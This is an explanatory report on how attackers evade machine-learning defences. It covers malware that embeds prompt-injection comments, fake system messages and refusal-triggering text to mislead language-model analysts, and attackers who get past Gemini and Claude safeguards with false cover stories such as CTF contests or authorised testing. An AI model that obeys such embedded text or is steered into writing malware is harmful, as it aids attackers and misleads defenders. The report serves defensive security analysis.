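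To do harm with a false description of a photograph, an attacker needs a system that acts on the description, such as a filter that decides which pictures a website will publish. The tests did not include such a system.

The Cylance attack has the most obvious use, since malware authors already need to evade antivirus products and adding text to a file takes no skill. Even so, PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, a case record organised by MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classifies it as an exercise. Criminals had other ways to disguise malware in 2019, and the tests by Skylight and Cylance could not show whether any of them switched to this one.

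## Records of real attacks

Security companies learn what attackers do by examining malware uploaded to scanning sites, monitoring customers' computers and investigating break-ins. Companies that run AI models can also see what suspicious users ask for. The records these companies publish include many attempts to fool AI systems and many cases of criminals using AI to write malware, but none describes an attacker computing a gradient.

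### Text aimed at AI analysts

Security teams increasingly use language models to judge whether suspicious files are malicious or to explain their code to analysts. Some malware authors have responded by adding text meant to manipulate the model. Check Point's *AI Evasion* describes an early example, an apparently unfinished program uploaded to VirusTotal in June 2025. According to Information Security Buzz, Check Point said the attempt failed.

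In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) of Cisco Talos, the network company's security research group, counted 84 such samples from January 2025 to July 2026. They belong to four malware families. The oldest is FRUITSHELL, a short script that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. It begins with a two-line comment that tells AI tools the script is harmless and gives a false account of its purpose. Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine unrelated scripts from at least four attackers.

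Fetterman reports that in laboratory tests, the best techniques steered the AI's analysis in the attacker's favour about 35% of the time. This doesn't show how often the 84 samples got past anyone's defences. The figure is also for a single analysis. A company could have three models read each file and investigate if any of them raised an alarm. If the models erred independently, all three would be fooled only about 4% of the time (0.35³). The real figure would probably be higher, because text that misleads one model may well mislead another.

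In August 2026 the Slovak security company ESET described a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used against a target in Ukraine. The script downloads and installs further malware, and it contains an unrelated comment asking for weapons advice. ESET thinks the group wanted an AI scanner to refuse the request and stop its analysis before it reached the malicious code. ESET does not name any product that the comment worked against.

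Other attackers have used longer text. Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* describes Mac malware that the research group SentinelLabs linked to North Korea. The malware contained 38 fake system messages about memory errors, expired logins and other faults, apparently to make an AI tool stop its analysis. ESET also mentions a software package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code, to fill the model's context window before it reached that code.

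Adding a comment to a script to change a classifier's answer is an evasion attack, like perturbing an image's pixels, because the attacker changes only the model's input. The computer skips comments when it runs the script, so the attacker avoids the usual risk of breaking a program by altering it.

The mechanism differs, however, because the comment works only if the model interprets its meaning. The model receives the analyst's question and the file's contents together, and it may treat a sentence in the file as an instruction. This would be indirect prompt injection in NIST's taxonomy.

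A refusal helps the attacker only if the rest of the system treats a missing verdict as a pass. If a refusal sends the file to a human analyst, the comment draws attention to malware that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. ESET therefore recommends that a missing verdict trigger further checks.

Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect this technique because the text has to be readable. They can search for the text, but a search for known phrases will miss new ones. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) explains that Talos's search tool, CAIRN, uses information about files, such as embedded prompts and the addresses of AI services, without running them. Fetterman's count of 84 samples therefore includes only those with traces Talos knew to look for.

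### Disguises made by AI

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) has published regular reports on how attackers use AI. They draw on break-ins that Google's subsidiary Mandiant investigates and on misuse of Google's model, Gemini. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) listed five kinds of malware with new AI features. Attackers had used three of them, including FRUITSHELL, in real operations, and the other two were experimental.

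PROMPTFLUX, one of the experimental programs, tries to automate what researchers did in the laboratory when they had language models rewrite malware. It prompts Gemini for code that will evade antivirus software, and one version requests a complete rewrite of itself every hour. If this worked, a signature taken from one copy would soon fail to detect the next. But in at least some copies, the malware's author had switched off the function that replaces the program's code, and Google judged that the malware could not yet compromise a victim's device. The program also depended on a Gemini account, and Google disabled the assets behind it.

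PROMPTSTEAL, by contrast, was the first malware Google observed querying a language model during a real operation. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine. Disguised as an image generator, it queried an open-weight model for Windows commands to gather documents and information about the computer, then ran whatever the model returned. The commands weren't in the file, so a static detector could not find them there, although it could search for the prompts.

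Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a similar program, HONESTCUE, in February. HONESTCUE sends Gemini a prompt for the source code of its next stage, which downloads and starts other malware, then runs the result in memory without saving it to disk. The prompt would look harmless out of context, so refusal training offers little protection against it. Google thought one person or a small group was still testing the program. It had not yet seen government hackers gain any "breakthrough capabilities" from AI.

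By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had found two malicious programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, in operations against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained large amounts of filler code that a language model had apparently written to make them look ordinary. LONGSTREAM checked 32 times whether the computer was on daylight saving time. In CANFAIL, the model had left comments identifying blocks of code that were never used.

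This is essentially the good-word attack that spammers used twenty years earlier, and the Cylance bypass relied on the same idea. A language model makes the padding quicker to produce and more varied. Google doesn't report how many products the padding fooled or how well the programs would have evaded detection without it, so it is unknown whether the padding helped.

In September 2026 Talos described CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that chooses its next action, such as stealing data or hiding itself more deeply, by polling four commercial models and taking a vote. It therefore doesn't need to get its commands from an attacker-controlled server, as most malware does, which defenders can find and block. But the copy Talos found had placeholders instead of working account keys, and Help Net Security reports that the researchers never saw it complete an attack.

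### Getting models to write malware

Attackers have mostly got past refusals by lying about who they are. In one exchange that Google recorded, a hacker linked to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the hacker had already broken into. Gemini declined. The hacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, a legal hacking competition, and Gemini helped. The hacker reused this story in later requests. Google Threat Intelligence Group also reports that an Iranian group posed as a student with a final-year project.

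Gemini had no way to check these stories, but Google could see other activity by the same users and take action against the accounts.

Cisco Talos obtained AI chat logs and coding sessions that attackers had accidentally left exposed online. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers had used tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini to write malware and look for vulnerabilities, and had easily bypassed the models' safeguards. Cisco Talos found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate methods of avoiding refusals. Researchers may be studying more complicated jailbreaks than most criminals need, though attackers careless enough to expose their logs may also be less skilled than others.

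IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes a script that a criminal group used during an attack in early 2026 to keep access to a server for more than a week. IBM believes that a language model wrote the script, citing its extensive comments, careful error handling and clear variable names. Some of those names revealed the script's malicious purpose, so either the model had no safeguards against writing it or the safeguards failed. IBM calls the malware "relatively unspectacular" and suspects that a less advanced model produced it.

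In another case, the British security company Sophos found a collection of evasion tools after an unusual computer in a customer's network set off alerts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools*. The attackers had AI agents read published security research, reproduce the techniques and test them against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. People reviewed the results before each new round. The attackers had described the work as an authorised security test, which Sophos thinks was partly a way to get past Claude's safeguards.

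The agents built nearly 80 modules and reported that almost all worked after repeated improvement. Sophos did not find clear support for this claim in the test results. The method resembles a label-only attack on private copies of the products, except that people and agents, rather than an optimisation algorithm, propose the changes.

There are far fewer records of the remaining route, which is to alter what a coding assistant reads so that it writes insecure code. The closest case comes from Google's November 2026 report. North Korean hackers changed a settings file so that the coding assistant Claude Code downloaded a backdoor whenever a user started it, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. But the settings file made the software run a command, so the attack did not depend on the model making a mistake. Someone who can plant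 such a file has little reason to search for a variable name that might lead the model to write insecure code.

### How much reaches victims

Individual cases show what attackers can do, but not how often they do it. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, looked for them on customers' computers, and found 12. Most of the others were demonstrations, samples that companies used to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with an AI product's name attached.

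Eight of the 12 samples were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers think was written partly with a language model. (Unit 42 gives the number as seven in its text, but it lists eight files, and only eight brings the total to 12.) The most widespread sample was a fake recipe application, which appeared in more than 50 organisations, so the number of samples is a poor guide to the number of victims.

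Unit 42's search had other limits. It covered customers' computers only from December 2024 to June 2025, although the report came out in August 2026. It therefore could not have found samples that first circulated after June 2025, including most of the cases above. It also looked only for exact copies, using a digital fingerprint of each file, so it would have missed even slightly altered versions. Such a search is likely to undercount evasion attacks, which consist of altering files.

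However, some of the 405 samples had hardly any connection to AI, such as programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency and had "ChatGPT" in their filenames. The 3% therefore doesn't measure how much malware involves AI or how often AI-written malware succeeds.

Sophos reviewed customer cases from the 12 months up to June 2026 and counted 38 malicious incidents that involved AI. Help Net Security's *Attackers impersonate popular AI brands to spread malware* (2026) reports that criminals targeted AI products or brands in 35 of them, mostly by offering fake versions of popular software. The clearest example of AI-generated attack tools, according to Sophos, was a remote-control program that its author had developed over several days with a Claude coding agent.

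Both studies found that criminals often use AI as bait. They reveal less about how often criminals use it to write code, because signs of AI authorship are easily lost. Lindsay Kaye of the security company HUMAN Security said in Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026) that tidy comments and emojis often reveal that AI wrote a script. But compiling the code into a finished program removes the comments, and obfuscation hides other clues. In her current job, Kaye had not knowingly analysed any malware written entirely by AI.

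Analysts can also wrongly conclude that AI helped write malware. Unit 42 thinks the release of seven FunkSec builds in six days suggests help from a language model, but a programmer can make several builds of the same program in an afternoon. Sophos was more cautious about a ransomware case, calling the unusually detailed comments and well-structured code circumstantial evidence of AI use.

| Company | What it examined | Result |
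|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos | Files with text aimed at AI analysis tools | 84 samples in four families |
| Unit 42 | 405 AI-related samples, matched against customers' computers | 12 found |
| Sophos | 12 months of customer incidents | 38 involving AI, 35 of them aimed at AI products or brands |
| Google | Misuse of Gemini, break-ins and other tracked activity | Individual cases, with no overall rate |

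All of these companies sell defences, and both alarming and reassuring results can help sales. Unit 42 states that Palo Alto Networks blocked every sample sent to its customers. Google warned in a November 2026 report that attacks now move too fast for people to handle alone, and introduced a product called Google AI Threat Defense in response, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*. The findings may still be true, but outsiders can't check most of the underlying data. Each company also sees mainly its own customers or users. Google, for example, has a much better view of requests to Gemini than of someone running an open-weight model at home.

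### Do attackers need gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* that attackers blocked by a machine-learning system generally try simple tricks, which often work. They had found no real attacker who used the optimisation methods that dominate the research literature.

One case study covered a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are websites that imitate a well-known company to steal passwords. The detector checked what a page looked like, because a page that resembles a bank's login page but has the wrong web address is probably fake. The attacker therefore wants a page that people recognise as the bank's but the detector does not.

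The researchers looked at real phishing pages that had caused the detector trouble. The attackers had used methods such as cropping, blurring or partly covering the images that the detector relied on. Anyone can do this with ordinary image software and, unlike PGD, it doesn't require access to the detector or a substitute for it.

These changes were not small by the measures used for image classifiers, since replacing a page's background can change most of its pixels by a large amount. In *"Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?"*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice such changes in two studies with 470 participants. Most pages altered to evade a detector deceived people about as well as unaltered phishing pages. Participants noticed added typing errors more readily than a replaced background, although L∞ or L2 distance would rank the background as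 the larger change.

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) reviewed published attacks and the limited evidence that anyone had used them outside research, and concluded that most organisations don't need robust models. Adopting one lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, even if the attack it guards against never comes. A cheaper measure outside the model, such as restricting who can submit inputs, will often reduce the risk more.

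Whether a robust model is worth having depends strongly on the number of attacks. Suppose a company classifies a million documents a year, and a robust model would misclassify an extra 1% of them, or 10,000. If the company faces 50 evasion attempts a year, then even a robust model that stops them all is worth having only if a successful attack does at least 200 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. A company that faces 50,000 attempts could justify the model much more easily. Raff and colleagues accept that robust models are necessary in some cases. Malware detection is an obvious candidate, since every malicious file has an author who wants it to get through.

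One objection is that successful evasion may leave no record. A detector logs what it catches, and incident reports omit attacks that nobody noticed. Even if an analyst later finds the altered file, they may not be able to tell how the attacker chose the changes. In the Android experiments, the learned attack and the random one added items from the same list, so an analyst who saw only the finished app could easily mistake an optimised choice for a random one.

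The objection is weaker against the phishing study, because its pages came from the detector's difficult cases, not its successes. But this study, too, could include only pages that somebody had eventually recognised as phishing. The evidence supports the claim that simple methods are common and often sufficient, but it can't rule out the use of advanced ones.

Another objection is that AI is making advanced methods cheaper. Suppose, hypothetically, that a simple trick costs $20 to prepare and works half the time, while an optimised attack costs $500 and works 95% of the time. Each success would cost $40 with the trick and about $526 with the optimised attack, so a sensible criminal would choose the trick. If an AI agent could prepare the optimised attack for $30, its cost per success would fall to about $32, and the criminal would switch. In early 2025, AI agents were already attempting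 to break published defences for less than $4 each.

Google's recent reports show how quickly attacks can become easier to carry out. In one case from the second quarter of 2026, an attacker used a coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) also quotes Google as saying in September that it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets, but Google reported such use two months later.

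The new system, exploit_agent, uses several models to find and exploit software flaws without a person directing each step. Hindustan Times links it to activity against French websites. But Google's chief threat analyst said attackers were mostly going after known, unfixed flaws faster and on a larger scale, without fundamentally new methods. So far AI has made familiar attacks easier too, which gives criminals less reason to switch to complicated ones. Whether they adopt gradient attacks probably depends on how well defenders block the simple methods.

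### What practitioners say

Surveys of people who build or run machine-learning systems suggest that most organisations have not made evasion a priority. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning*, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their systems. The organisations named poisoning more often than evasion as the attack that would hurt them most.

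Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 practitioners for *Industrial Practitioners' Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning*. Many confused attacks on a model with ordinary security problems such as stolen passwords. They also considered the security of the whole workflow, from collecting data to using the model's output, whereas researchers usually study a model by itself. The confusion could lead a company to overlook evasion, but considering the whole workflow may be a better starting point for defending a product.

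Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about why they did not use the defences that researchers recommend (*"Security is not my field, I'm a stats major"*, 2023). Some had never learned about the attacks, and many could not judge how likely one was. Their employers also rewarded them for things other than security. A developer who gives up accuracy to stop an attack that nobody has seen will find this hard to justify to a manager.

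Interviews with 15 or 21 people can reveal such reasons but not how common they are. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023) and 271 for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024). In the first survey, organisations that had faced threats or expected to become targets had more defences. In the second, the researchers compared six widely studied kinds of attack with how companies use AI. Each kind was possible in at least some cases, but research often assumed that the attacker had more information than an outsider normally would.

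These answers depend on what practitioners know, so a company that doesn't look for evasion will truthfully report that it hasn't seen any. People who volunteer for a survey on AI security may also be more interested in the subject than their colleagues. All five studies predate the AI agents that attackers used in 2026.

### Securing the system around the model

If attackers choose the easiest way in, making the model more robust may only lead them to attack another part of the system. Microsoft's security testers reached a similar view after examining more than 100 of the company's AI products. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues advise testers to look at the whole system, because simple attacks on its weak points often work better than sophisticated attacks on the model. One video-processing application used an outdated video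 library, which an attacker could have exploited without fooling any model.

The fake recipe application in Unit 42's study shows how other parts of a system can make up for a classifier's mistake. The file carried a valid digital signature, so static detection at first treated it as legitimate. Other checks flagged it because hardly any programs in the organisation came from the same signer and the file's contents looked compressed or encrypted. Running the file in a sandbox then confirmed that it was malicious. To succeed, the attacker would have had to fool all of these checks, and Unit 42 reports that no copy ran successfully on a protected computer.

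ESET recommends the same layered approach for AI analysis tools and argues that no single language model should be able to declare a file safe. Its vice president for AI, Juraj Janosik, says in Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (2026) that some other layers may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. A sandbox, for example, monitors what a program does and does not use the comments in its code.

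Extra layers of defense help less when they share a weakness. Two language models that read the same file may both be misled by the same comment, and a human analyst who sees only the model's summary may never read the original. The potential harm also depends on the model's permissions. Misleading text can cause a wrong label even when the model can only label files, but ESET warns that if the model can also open files with other tools, an attacker might hijack those tools to run the malware the model was supposed to examine.
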